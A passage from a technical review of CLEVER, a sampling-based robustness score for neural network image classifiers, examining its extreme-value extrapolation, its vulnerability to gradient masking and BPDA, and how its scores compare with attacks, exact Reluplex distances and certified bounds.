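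This slope is a linear function, one of the easiest kinds to maximise. Polyak and Shcherbakov show that even in ten dimensions, it takes about 8.9 million random points to get within 5 per cent of a linear function's maximum over the unit ball with 95 per cent probability. They also construct a function whose minimum is −1, but which stays above −0.5 except in a thin cap at one side of the ball. In 15 dimensions, the cap has about 10⁻¹⁵ of the ball's volume. Methods that extrapolate from the ranked sample values also fail here, because they predict a minimum near −0.5. CLEVER's fit is an extrapolation of this kind, applied to maxima instead of minima.

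Sampling more points helps very little. *Fast PAC Global Optimization via Restarted Langevin* (2026) derives how fast the best of n random points approaches the optimum. Applied to slopes, this rate means the gap between L and the steepest sampled slope shrinks like n^(−1/c). For a smooth peak inside the ball, c is half the number of inputs, so c = 392 for an MNIST image. Going from one batch of 1,024 points to all 512,000 would then close only 1.6 per cent of the gap, and halving the gap would take 2³⁹² (about 10¹¹⁸) times as many points.

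These rates hold only for very large n, and actual progress can be slower. *Improving exploration strategies in large dimensions and rate of convergence* (2022) shows this for random search, and calls a problem high-dimensional when the number of points is far below 2ᵈ. With 512,000 points, or about 2¹⁹, problems with many more than 20 inputs are high-dimensional by this definition.

The steepest slopes of a trained network might still be spread throughout the ball, in which case a moderate sample would find slopes close to L. But the calculation removes the general reason to expect this, so the evidence has to come from tests on actual networks.

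### Many curves fit the same maxima

A large c also makes the upper end hard to determine from the sample. The table compares three reverse Weibull curves, all with b = c/100.

| Shape c | Upper end a | Maxima below 2.99 | Maxima below 3.00 | Maxima below 3.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.10 | 7% | 37% | 90% |
| 50 | 3.50 | 7% | 37% | 88% |
| 392 | 6.92 | 7% | 37% | 87% |

The curves nearly coincide over the range of the data, but with a margin of 2 they would give CLEVER scores of 0.65, 0.57 and 0.29. Five hundred maxima provide very little basis for choosing between the last two curves. As c grows further, the curve approaches a Gumbel curve and its upper end goes to infinity, which may be why Weng and Zhang's optimiser sometimes diverged. Their penalty on c favours curves with smaller upper ends, and so higher scores.

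Weng and colleagues checked their fits with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It measures the largest vertical gap between the fitted curve and the observed share of maxima below each value. It then computes a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the maxima came from the curve. A p-value of 0.05 or less counts as a rejection. The paper reports the share of images without a rejection for eleven networks, two norms and three choices of rival class. The lowest share is 93.3 per cent, for the MNIST network with bounded ReLUs, and most of the others are 100 per cent. Weng and colleagues take this as validation of the reverse Weibull curve.

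A curve can pass the test and still be wrong. With 500 maxima, the test rejects a curve only if D exceeds about 0.061. The three curves in the table are never more than 0.025 apart, so if the maxima came from one of them, each of the others would usually pass too. All three could pass, although their upper ends differ by a factor of more than two.

The fitted curves also pass the test too often. The standard p-values are valid only for a curve chosen without using the data. In that case, about 5 per cent of the tests should reject a correct curve by chance, and the probability of no rejection among 500 images would be about 10⁻¹¹. But CLEVER fits the curve to the same maxima that it then tests, which brings the curve closer to them and makes D smaller. The released script also makes several fits and keeps the one that does best on this test. A fairer check would fit the curve to half of the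 batches and test it on the other half.

For the ReLU networks, a fit that passes the test implies that no more than about 12 per cent of the 500 batches had the same maximum, because if a share J of the maxima were exactly equal, any continuous curve would have a gap D of at least J/2 at that value. The steepest regions therefore probably filled less than about 1/8,000 of the ball, since otherwise more batches would have hit them. Most of the maxima were below L, so the score depended on the extrapolation.

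### More batches and the older slope method

For most networks, the scores hardly change with more batches, but this does not settle these objections. More batches reduce the random error of the fit, but the theorem is about larger batches, and the paper used 1,024 points in every batch.

Changing the batch size would be a sharper test, and it needs no new gradients. One can merge the 500 batches in pairs and keep the larger maximum of each pair. If the original maxima follow a reverse Weibull curve, the merged ones follow the curve

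[exp(−((a − y)/b)ᶜ)]² = exp(−2·((a − y)/b)ᶜ),

which has the same upper end a and the same shape c. If the fitted upper end rises with every merger, the first estimate was too low.

Another reply is that CLEVER does much better than Wood and Zhang's 1996 method, which also fits a reverse Weibull curve to batch maxima but uses slopes between pairs of points. Wood and Zhang designed their method for functions of one variable. For the convolutional CIFAR network with random rival classes, it gave an average l2 score of 2.50, while CLEVER gave 0.146. An attack found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.372, so the older method's scores were far too high. For one MNIST network, the older method gave an l-infinity distance of 5.3, although no pixel can change by more than 1.

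Most of the difference arises because the older method compares pairs of points, which measures only how fast the margin changes along the line between them. In 3,072 dimensions, the gradient's component along a random direction is typically about 1/55 of the gradient's length, and the largest component among 1,024 random directions is about 1/17. This predicts that the older method's average score would be about 17 times CLEVER's, which matches the reported averages. For the convolutional MNIST network, which has 784 inputs, the same calculation predicts a ratio of about 9, and the reported averages give 8.

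The comparison is good evidence for sampling gradients, but it is also evidence against the extrapolation. Both methods estimate the same L, but the slopes between the older method's sampled pairs were rarely close to it, and the reverse Weibull fit did not correct for this. The attack's distances imply that the older method's slope estimates were too low by a factor of at least about 6 on average. CLEVER avoids this error because each gradient covers every direction at its point, but it still has to extrapolate from the sampled points to the rest of the ball.

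### Later tests and uses

*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compared CLEVER's slope estimates with those of lipDT, a method with guaranteed results. CLEVER's estimates were nearly always lower, by about 1 per cent on average. This is the best support for the approximation, but some of the networks tested had a single input, and a sample covers a line far better than a ball in thousands of dimensions.

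The same experiments also produced a large error. While a ReLU network with 3,000 neurons was training, CLEVER estimated its Lipschitz constant at about 127 at one step and below 4 at all the others. Without the guaranteed method, which showed that the 127 was wrong, nobody could have told whether the network had briefly become very steep. No sampled slope can exceed the true constant, so the overestimate must have come from the fitted curve.

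Control engineers still use extreme value fits for systems whose equations they do not know. *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (2022) and *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) both estimate Lipschitz constants by fitting a reverse Weibull curve to the steepest slopes between pairs of data points. They cannot use a guaranteed bound like Fast-Lip's, which is computed from a network's weights, because there is no network to analyse.

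The most careful version is in *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (Zaker, Angeli and Lavaei, 2025), which studies the stability of large systems made of many small parts. If the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects the fit, the algorithm collects more data or changes the sampling. Otherwise it adds a safety margin to the estimated upper end a, equal to 1.645 times the standard error of a for 95 per cent confidence. A CLEVER score with such a margin would be lower and would reflect the uncertainty in the fit.

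The margin covers only the random error of the fit and assumes that the reverse Weibull curve is correct. The usual formula for the standard error is valid only if c is above 2. Zaker and colleagues state that the plain estimate converges to the true constant only as the number and size of the batches grow without bound and the points in each pair approach each other. They claim full confidence in their stability guarantee only when the Lipschitz constant is given rather than estimated. Sampling is easier in their setting because each part of the system has only a few variables.

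For networks with known weights, certified bounds avoid the extrapolation. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes guaranteed upper bounds on local Lipschitz constants and uses them to certify an MNIST classifier at radii from 1/2 down to 1/256. Its bounds also tracked attack success rates on two networks, one of them trained for robustness.

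## Whether gradient masking defeats CLEVER

CLEVER extrapolates from sampled gradients, so it works only if those gradients reflect how the margin changes. Gradient masking makes some networks' gradients uninformative without making the networks robust. The gradients may be zero, point in a useless direction or change randomly from run to run. An attack that follows them fails even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Goodfellow argued in 2018 that masking also makes CLEVER scores misleading.

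### Saturated units and rounded inputs

A sigmoid unit outputs 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends, where the unit is called saturated. At z = 20 the true slope is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, but a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds the output to exactly 1. If the software computes the slope as output × (1 − output), it gets 0. Back-propagation multiplies the slopes of successive layers, so if every path through the network includes a zero slope, the whole gradient is zero.

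Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, studied a training penalty that pushes hidden units into saturation. A simple gradient attack cut the accuracy of an ordinary sigmoid network to 2.5 per cent, but left the saturated network at 96.6 per cent. More than 98 per cent of the saturated network's gradient entries were exactly zero. Brendel and Bethge then computed gradients with slightly less steep sigmoids, which barely changed the units' outputs, and used them to make adversarial images. These images cut the original saturated network's accuracy to 1.7 per cent.

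Rounding the inputs also masks gradients. If a program rounds each pixel to one of a few levels before the network receives it, a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value. The gradient is then zero except at the jumps between levels.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

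### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow starts with a network that is easy to fool and puts a staircase function in front of it:

h(x) = ceil(cx)/c,

where ceil rounds up to the next whole number and c is the number of steps per unit. For the three-neuron network with c = 10, an input of 1.13 becomes 1.2. The new margin is g(h(x)), and at x = 0 it is still 2. Just past x = 1.2, the rounded input jumps to 1.3 and the margin drops to −0.2, so the answer changes at a distance of about 1.2.

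A random point lands on a jump with probability zero, so every slope CLEVER samples is 0. The function looks constant, so the score is the cap, R. With R = 5, the score is about four times the true distance.

The theorem behind CLEVER does not cover a function with jumps, because such a function has no finite Lipschitz constant. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp that takes up a fraction δ of the step. The function is now Lipschitz continuous, and its slope on a ramp is 1/δ. With δ = 0.01, the steepest slope of the three-neuron margin rises from 4 to 400, and the valid bound is 2/400 = 0.005. The theorem now applies, but the sample may give the wrong slope. With δ = 10⁻⁸, there is about a 99.5 per cent chance that all 512,000 points miss the ramps, in which case the score is again R. A larger sample does not solve the problem, because δ can always be made smaller.

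The narrow dent described earlier relied on the same weakness, but someone had to place it in a gap between the sampled points. A staircase needs no such placement because it hides the slope around every point, and it can arise from rounding, an ordinary step in image processing.

With many inputs, the ramps have to be much narrower, because a single pixel on a ramp is enough to produce a slope. Goodfellow's illustration uses 255 steps and ramps a fifth of a step wide. In a random 784-pixel image, about 157 pixels would then lie on ramps, and CLEVER would measure a slope almost everywhere. For an ImageNet photograph, δ would have to be about 10⁻¹³ to keep the chance that any of 512,000 samples touches a ramp below 1 per cent. For most pixel values, a ramp that narrow fits between two neighbouring 32-bit numbers, so it becomes a jump again when computed at that precision.

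Goodfellow's second argument is that a computer rounds every result to a finite number of bits, so any function it evaluates either stays constant or moves in jumps. He concludes that no real use of CLEVER can satisfy the conditions of its theory, and that numerical problems such as saturated sigmoids can cause failures that are hard to predict. His remark that an estimate of a bound is not a bound matters in practice because CLEVER does not detect these failures, so someone who gets a high score cannot tell whether the model is robust or its gradients have vanished.

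### What the reply disputes and what it concedes

On the project's code page, huanzhang12 calls Goodfellow's comments "inappropriate and not applicable". The page describes CLEVER as a tool for network designers, who can see how their network processes its input, and calls the argument about digital computers incorrect.

That rejection is largely justified, because ordinary rounding does not make CLEVER's gradients vanish. CLEVER gets its gradients from automatic differentiation, which applies the rules of calculus to each operation in a program as if the operation used real numbers. For the margin 5 − 4x, it returns −4, even though the computed margin moves in tiny jumps. A method that compared the outputs at two very close inputs could find no difference and report a slope of zero. CLEVER's gradients describe the real-number network rather than the one the computer runs, but most certificates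 have the same limitation.

The staircase is different because its flat steps have zero slope, even when the gradient is computed with access to the network's internals. In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng and colleagues link Goodfellow's concern to black-box attacks, which have to estimate gradients from outputs alone, but the zero slope means the concern applies beyond those attacks. They also acknowledge that such a transformation "hinders the direct use of CLEVER". They state that CLEVER gives a reasonable score "unless backpropagation fails", which leaves open how a user would notice the failure.

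Weng and colleagues originally claimed that CLEVER applies to any neural network classifier. The reply also narrows that claim to cases where the designer using the score knows every processing step and can deal with the ones that mask gradients. It does not claim that the score is a proven lower bound.

Weng and colleagues answer the saturation objection by saying that they always compute gradients from the raw class scores. This avoids softmax, which is one common cause of masking. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found softmax masking gradients in ordinary classifiers that decide whether a voter has marked a ballot, as they report in *Busting the Paper Ballot*. For one image, a network's two class scores were 49.2 and −48.6. In 32-bit arithmetic, softmax turned them into exactly 1 and 0, and the gradient of the usual training loss was zero.

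One of their networks gave all the same answers under a standard attack on that loss, even when the attack could change every pixel by the full range from black to white. When Mahmood and colleagues ran the same attack on the difference between the raw scores, every answer changed. CLEVER samples the gradient of that difference, the margin, so this kind of masking would not have affected CLEVER.

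Using raw scores does not help when hidden units saturate, as in Brendel and Bethge's sigmoid network, because the gradient must still pass back through those units. Weng and colleagues also point out that CLEVER samples many perturbed images, so it should reach beyond any small region around the original image where gradients are masked. That is plausible for a small region, but a staircase function masks the gradient throughout the ball that CLEVER samples.

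Automatic differentiation can also return the wrong slope at every number the computer can represent, at least in networks built for the purpose. *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (Lee, Park and Aiken, 2023) describes a program that computes x plus a constant, so its slope is 1. The program has a ReLU kink at each of these numbers, and with suitable weights automatic differentiation returns the same wrong slope at all of them.

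*Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2026) proves a much more general result. For almost any choice of outputs and almost any choice of gradients, some floating-point network with ReLU or another common activation function produces both. A network can therefore give the same answers as a fragile classifier while its computed gradient is zero at every input. Lee and colleagues show that, for a large class of networks, automatic differentiation is correct for most settings of the weights. However, their theorems concern gradients with respect to the weights, and CLEVER needs gradients with respect to the input.

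### Computing gradients past a known obstacle

To handle the staircase, Weng and colleagues used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), a technique that Athalye and colleagues had developed for attacks. The program runs the classifier as usual, including the step that masks the gradient, but replaces that step with a similar function that has useful slopes when it computes the gradient. Rounding leaves an image nearly unchanged, so the replacement can be the identity function, which returns its input and has slope 1.

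CLEVER with BPDA draws a random point x, computes the transformed point h(x), and uses the gradient of the original network's margin at h(x). In the three-neuron example with c = 10, the sampled point 1.13 becomes 1.2, where the margin's slope is 4. The score drops from R to 2/4 = 0.5, below the true distance of about 1.2.

Weng and colleagues tested this on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier. They used two transformations that mask gradients, reducing each colour channel from 8 bits to 3 and JPEG compression at 75 per cent quality. They chose 100 validation images at random, skipped any that the network misclassified, and drew 200 batches of 1,024 points for each score. The table gives average l2 scores.

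| Rival class | No transformation | 3-bit colour | JPEG | Attack's average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most probable | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 | 0.528 |
| Least probable | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 | 0.661 |

The transformations lowered the scores by 19 to 28 per cent, so with BPDA, masking gradients in these two ways no longer raises a model's CLEVER score. The results do not show whether the scores are accurate for the transformed classifiers, because the paper gives only one attack distance for each rival class and no separate attack results for rounded or compressed images.

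Weng and colleagues call the result the model's intrinsic robustness. It is close to the robustness of the network behind the transformation, which can differ from that of the whole classifier. Suppose the three-neuron network rounds its input up to a whole number, and the starting input is 0.9. The rounded input is 1, where the margin is 1. With R = 1, CLEVER with BPDA finds the correct steepest slope of 4 and returns 0.25. But any input just above 1 rounds up to 2, where the margin is −3. The answer therefore changes at a distance of about 0.1, so the score is too high even though the sampling worked correctly.

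The same thing can happen with 3-bit colour. Raising a pixel from 63 to 64 on the 8-bit scale moves its rounded value from 32 to 64, so the network receives a change 32 times as large as the one the attacker made. BPDA treats the two changes as equal. Because rounding can add up to a full step to any change, a safe radius in the l-infinity norm would have to be smaller by one step, about 0.125. The original CLEVER paper's average l-infinity scores for ImageNet networks were 0.001 to 0.003, so subtracting a step would leave no safe radius.

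### Second-order CLEVER

The other extension in *On Extensions of CLEVER* uses curvature. Ordinary CLEVER assumes that the margin falls at its steepest rate all the way from x₀. The second-order version starts from the slope at x₀ and limits how quickly the slope can change. It needs three numbers:

- γ is the margin at x₀.
- b is the norm of the margin's gradient at x₀.
- a is the largest norm of the margin's Hessian in the ball of radius R. The Hessian is the table of rates at which each entry of the gradient changes as each input changes.

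For any change δ within the ball,

g(x₀ + δ) ≥ γ − b‖δ‖ − ½a‖δ‖².

Solving for the distance at which the right-hand side reaches zero gives the radius

min((−b + √(b² + 2aγ))/a, R).

For example, the margin 2 − x − x²/2 has γ = 2, b = 1 and a = 1 at x = 0. The radius is √5 − 1 ≈ 1.24, which is the exact distance. With R = 2, the steepest slope is 3 and the first-order bound is only 0.67.

The formula gives a guarantee if a is exact or too large. Second-order CLEVER estimates a by sampling Hessian norms and fitting a reverse Weibull curve, so its score is, like the ordinary one, an estimate and not a guarantee. It also requires a twice-differentiable function, such as a network with tanh or sigmoid units. In a ReLU network, the Hessian is zero wherever it exists, and the formula reduces to γ/b. For the three-neuron network that gives 2, well above the true distance of 1.25.

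Weng and colleagues compared the two versions on a seven-layer tanh network for CIFAR images. The second-order score was higher for 82 per cent of the images when the rival was the second most probable class, but for only 24 per cent when the rival was chosen at random. With random rivals, the second-order version lowered the average score from 0.049 to 0.036, while an attack's average distance was 0.264.

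Second-order CLEVER can give a tighter bound on smooth networks, but it does not answer Goodfellow's objection. When tanh units saturate, the measured gradient and curvature both shrink towards zero. With γ = 2 and both a and b at one millionth, the formula gives a radius of about 2,000, so the score is capped at R. Smoothing the corners of Goodfellow's ramps would make the staircase twice differentiable, but the sample would almost always miss the regions where it curves.

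### Masking that nobody has identified

BPDA works only if the user knows which step masks the gradient and has a good replacement for it. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) proposes a defence that exploits this requirement, using transformations designed to defeat BPDA, whose usual form assumes that the transformed image stays close to the original. When training causes the masking, there may be no separate step to replace. Goodfellow allowed that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates to a user who knows the cause of the masking and can remove it, so BPDA answers his specific example, but CLEVER can still fail without the user noticing.

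Some checks can reveal masking. A tester can count how many sampled gradients are exactly zero, which would expose the staircase and Brendel and Bethge's network. *DRIFT* (2025) applied another check to a defence for image classifiers, comparing the slope from automatic differentiation with the change in output between two nearby inputs. For the three-neuron network with c = 10, automatic differentiation gives a slope of 0 at x = 1.15. Comparing the margins 0.2 to either side gives −4, the slope of the original network. Comparing them 0.01 to either side gives 0 again, because both inputs lie on the same step. The check therefore depends on choosing a distance larger than the steps, and a user who does not suspect masking does not know their size.

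Athalye and colleagues list signs of gradient masking that testers can find by running attacks. Masking is likely if random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, or if an attack allowed to change images by any amount still fails on some of them. They caution that these signs may not cover every case. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that no single procedure handles masking in all settings.

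An attack hampered by gradient masking may find only a distant adversarial example, but that distance is still a valid upper bound on the distance to the nearest one. A CLEVER score inflated by masking is not a bound in either direction. Attacks that do not use gradients could prove the score too high by finding an adversarial example at a smaller distance.

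## How CLEVER scores compare with attacks and exact distances

Most published tests of CLEVER compare its scores with the distances at which attacks found adversarial examples. These tests date from around 2018 and cover small MNIST and CIFAR classifiers and ImageNet models from 2017 or earlier. A score can be lower than the distance found by every known attack and still be far from the true minimum distance, and scores that are roughly right can still rank two similar models incorrectly. The evidence on agreement with attacks, accuracy and ranking therefore has to be assessed separately.

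### Networks, images and attacks

Weng and colleagues tested eight small networks and three ImageNet models (ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and MobileNet). The small networks were four each for MNIST and CIFAR: a network with one hidden layer of softplus units (the MLP), a seven-layer convolutional network (the CNN), and two versions of the CNN, each with a defence against attacks. For each image, they computed scores against the second most probable class, a random class and the least probable class. They used 500 images for each small network and 100 for each ImageNet model. They also computed untargeted scores for 100 images on the small networks.

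Two attacks supplied upper bounds. The CW attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), minimises the squared l2 size of the change plus a penalty that applies until the rival class has the highest output. I-FGSM repeatedly moves every pixel by a small fixed step in whichever direction favours the rival class, which suits the l-infinity norm. Both attacks succeeded on every image. A CLEVER score above an attack's distance is certainly too high, but a score below it may also be too high.

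### Scores above an attack's distance

The table gives the share of ImageNet images whose l2 score was larger than the change the CW attack found.

| Network | Second most probable class | Random class | Least probable class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0% | 2% | 4% |
| ResNet-50 | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Inception-v3 | 15% | 23% | 25% |

These error rates are minimums, since a better attack could only raise them. Weng and colleagues note that for Inception-v3 the score and the attack's distance differed only slightly in these cases. No score exceeded an I-FGSM distance, and no l-infinity score exceeded either attack's distance, but those tests were easy to pass. I-FGSM does not look for small l2 changes, and its average l2 distances were about 3 to 9 times those of the CW attack. In the l-infinity norm, the average scores were at most 0.003, while the attacks' average distances were at least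 0.006.

For the small networks, the CLEVER paper gives only averages. Across all eleven networks and three rival classes, five of the 33 average l2 scores are above the CW attack's average.

| Network | Rival class | CLEVER | CW attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN with bounded ReLUs | Least probable | 3.312 | 2.349 |
| MNIST CNN with bounded ReLUs | Random | 2.565 | 1.923 |
| MNIST CNN with bounded ReLUs | Second most probable | 1.583 | 1.404 |
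| MNIST MLP | Second most probable | 1.383 | 1.128 |
| CIFAR MLP | Second most probable | 0.599 | 0.262 |

Comparing averages can hide individual scores that are too high. For Inception-v3 with a random target class, the average CLEVER score was 22 per cent below the attack's average distance, but 23 per cent of the individual scores were too high. If the average score is above the attack's average, the overestimates must be common or large.

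For the CIFAR MLP, the average CLEVER score hardly depends on the rival class (0.599, 0.597 and 0.620, from the most to the least probable), while the attack's distance rises from 0.262 to 0.673 and 1.123. The score apparently does not reflect which rivals are easy to reach.

The untargeted scores did better, with averages below both attacks' averages in both norms on all eight small networks. The untargeted score is the smallest of nine targeted ones, so a single overestimate doesn't raise it if another score is low enough. huanzhang12's shortcut of using only the second most probable class is risky because no other score can offset an overestimate. For the CIFAR MLP, the average CLEVER score was 0.219 untargeted and 0.599 for the second most probable class, although the CW attack needed similar average changes in the two cases (0.253 and 0.262). The two CLEVER averages cover different numbers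 of images, but that is unlikely to explain a factor of 2.7.

### Scores where the exact distance is known

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* compares CLEVER with exact distances from Reluplex on two MNIST networks small enough for Reluplex to handle. One has two layers and the other has three, with 20 neurons per layer. The figures are average l-infinity distances over 100 images.

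| Layers | Rival class | Best certificate | CLEVER | Exact | CW attack | CLEVER as share of exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Second most probable | 0.0197 | 0.0235 | 0.0415 | 0.0438 | 57% |
| 2 | Random | 0.0319 | 0.0428 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 | 55% |
| 2 | Least probable | 0.0462 | 0.0662 | 0.1171 | 0.1224 | 57% |
| 3 | Second most probable | 0.0171 | 0.0223 | 0.0423 | 0.0479 | 53% |
| 3 | Random | 0.0246 | 0.0385 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 | 56% |
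| 3 | Least probable | 0.0326 | 0.0566 | 0.1045 | 0.1121 | 54% |

On these networks, the CLEVER score was too low by almost half, although the paper describes it as close to the true minimum. It was still closer than the certificates, which reached 31 to 48 per cent of the exact distance. The attack was the most accurate of the three, at 4 to 19 per cent above the exact distance.

The figures also weaken the case for using the score to check for unseen attacks. Weng and colleagues suggest that if the score is far below an attack's distance, a more effective attack may exist. Here the attack's distances were about twice the scores, but a perfect attack would have reduced them by only 4 to 16 per cent, so most of the gap came from the scores being below the exact distances.

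Reluplex could not compute exact distances in the l2 norm. In four of the six cases, the slowest of the linear programming methods proved a larger average radius than CLEVER estimated. For the two-layer network and the second most probable class, the average certified radius was 0.564 and the average CLEVER score was 0.462. The certificate took 21 seconds per image, and up to 77 seconds in the other cases, so there was little reason to accept an estimate for networks this small.

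Two opposing errors could together produce a score of about half the distance. The slope bound is cautious, which lowers the score, but underestimating the slope raises it again. Jordan and Dimakis measured the second error directly by comparing CLEVER's slope estimates with exact local Lipschitz constants from LipMIP. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

| Network | Steepest sampled slope | CLEVER's slope estimate | Fast-Lip's guaranteed bound |
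|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1s against 7s, 784 inputs | 42% too low | 37% too low | 63% too high |
| Synthetic data, 10 inputs | 33% too low | 28% too high | 388% too high |

On MNIST, the fitted curve recovered only 5 of the 42 percentage points that the sample had missed, so the score would be about 59 per cent above the radius that the true slope certifies. On the synthetic data, the curve overshot, and the score would be about 22 per cent below that radius. These errors are in opposite directions, so no fixed correction factor would fix both. Both networks have three hidden layers of only 20 to 30 units, and image classifiers have far more regions where the sample could miss a steep slope. When CLEVER is close to the true distance, that may be partly because its errors cancel.

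Reluplex could not finish on larger networks, where the true average distance lies between the average certified lower bound and the average distance found by the attack. These averages are again in the l-infinity norm, with a random target class.

| Network | Best certificate | CLEVER | CW attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0339 | 0.0708 | 0.1291 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.0243 | 0.0717 | 0.1484 |
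| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0082 | 0.0793 | 0.1303 |
| CIFAR, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.0017 | 0.0147 | 0.0235 |
| CIFAR, 6 layers of 2,048 | 0.0009 | 0.0131 | 0.0187 |
| CIFAR, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.0013 | 0.0112 | 0.0218 |

CLEVER scores stay between 48 and 70 per cent of the attack's distance, while the certificate drops from about a quarter of that distance to about a twentieth. If the attack comes nearly as close to the exact distance here as on the tiny networks, the scores are again somewhat more than half the true distance and the certificates are nearly useless. But that is an extrapolation from networks with 20 neurons per layer. For the six-layer CIFAR network, the true average could be anywhere between the bounds of 0.0009 and 0.0187, so the score could be 14 times too high. The lower bounds are certificates from 2018, and current branch-and-bound verifiers could probably narrow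 these ranges considerably.

### Whether the scores put models in the right order

A score that was always 55 per cent of the true distance would rank models perfectly. The ratio of score to distance was nearly constant on the two tiny networks, but it varies widely on the networks in the CLEVER paper. This table shows the average l2 figures for a random rival class.

| Data | Network | CW attack | CLEVER | Ratio |
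|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CNN, distilled | 2.240 | 1.340 | 0.60 |
| MNIST | CNN | 2.005 | 1.227 | 0.61 |
| MNIST | CNN, bounded ReLUs | 1.923 | 2.565 | 1.33 |
| MNIST | MLP | 1.833 | 1.432 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR | MLP | 0.673 | 0.597 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR | CNN, distilled | 0.624 | 0.307 | 0.49 |
| CIFAR | CNN | 0.372 | 0.146 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR | CNN, bounded ReLUs | 0.303 | 0.103 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 0.46 |
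| ImageNet | MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 0.73 |
| ImageNet | Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 0.78 |

The two columns rank the CIFAR models in the same order. They rank the ImageNet models in reverse order, with ResNet-50 the most robust according to the attack and the least robust according to CLEVER. For MNIST, they agree on which model is more robust in only two of the six pairs. Over all three choices of rival class, they agree on 16 of 18 pairs for CIFAR, 7 of 18 for MNIST and 4 of 9 for ImageNet. The total is 27 of 45 pairs, compared with an average of 22.5 expected by chance.

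Weng and colleagues conclude that CLEVER is aligned with the robustness that strong attacks indicate. This is fair for CIFAR, where the attack's distances differ between networks by more than a factor of two, which is large enough to detect even with considerable error in the score. The MNIST distances differ by at most 22 per cent and the ImageNet ones by 9 per cent. CLEVER can't reliably detect differences that small, because the ratio of score to distance can vary by a factor of four. The l-infinity scores don't distinguish the ImageNet networks either, because the published averages for a random rival class are all 0.002.

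When the two rankings conflict, the CLEVER ranking is not necessarily wrong. The attack may have been less effective at finding small perturbations for ResNet-50. The comparison uses 100 images per model and gives no margins of error, so a difference of 9 per cent may also be due to chance.

The two tiny networks are the only ones in these tests whose true order we know. With a random rival class, the two-layer network is more robust (0.0777 against 0.0682). CLEVER ranks them correctly, but the attack narrowly reverses the order (0.0806 against 0.0811). With the second most probable class as the rival, the three-layer network is ahead by 2 per cent, and only the attack ranks them correctly. Both methods are right for the least probable class. Three comparisons between two networks are very little evidence, but they show that an attack's ranking can't be relied on to match the true order.

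### Defensive distillation and bounded ReLUs

Comparing a network with a defended version of itself is also a ranking problem, and it matters because developers want to know whether a defence works. The table gives the average untargeted l2 figures for the CNNs.

| Data | Measure | No defence | Distillation | Bounded ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CW attack | 1.500 | 1.548 | 1.337 |
| MNIST | CLEVER | 0.721 | 0.865 | 0.833 |
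| CIFAR | CW attack | 0.195 | 0.285 | 0.159 |
| CIFAR | CLEVER | 0.072 | 0.130 | 0.045 |

Defensive distillation retrains a network on the class probabilities that an earlier network produced, using a modified softmax. It seemed effective at first because it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95 to 0.5 per cent. Carlini and Wagner then showed with stronger attacks that it does not make networks significantly more robust. Weng and colleagues already had the attack that broke the defence when they developed CLEVER, and it succeeded on every image they tried. I-FGSM also reached a 100 per cent success rate after they raised its iterations from 50 to 250 for CIFAR and 500 for MNIST.

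A network's CLEVER score can rise even when its defence fails in practice. After distillation, the score rose by 20 per cent on MNIST and 81 per cent on CIFAR, which Weng and colleagues take as a sign that distillation makes a network more resilient. But the CW attack's distance rose by only 3 per cent on MNIST, which is barely a defence. On CIFAR it rose by 46 per cent, though from a very low starting point, and every image remained easy to attack.

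Still, the CLEVER score was a better guide here than the early attacks. Someone relying on the attacks' success rates would have thought the problem was nearly solved, while the CLEVER score indicated a modest gain. An attack-independent score is meant for cases like this, although nobody ran the test before the answer was known.

Even the CW attack may overstate the gain. With the least probable class as the rival, its average l2 distance on the distilled CIFAR network was 2.065. I-FGSM, which is not designed to minimize l2 distance, found adversarial examples on the same network at an average distance of 1.540, so the CW average was well above the minimum.

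Certificates give firmer evidence for adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* reports l-infinity radii from Fast-Lin for a three-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer. With a randomly chosen rival class, the average certified radius was 0.022 without a defence, 0.038 with distillation and 0.173 with adversarial training. The attack's average distance on an undefended network of the same size was 0.148. Since 0.173 is larger than 0.148, the adversarially trained network is more robust on average, however weak the attack or loose the certificate. The distillation figure doesn't prove the same, because 0.038 is far below 0.148 and the increase from 0.022 might only mean that the network became easier to verify. Adversarial training lowered the network's accuracy from 98.5 to 97.3 per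 cent.

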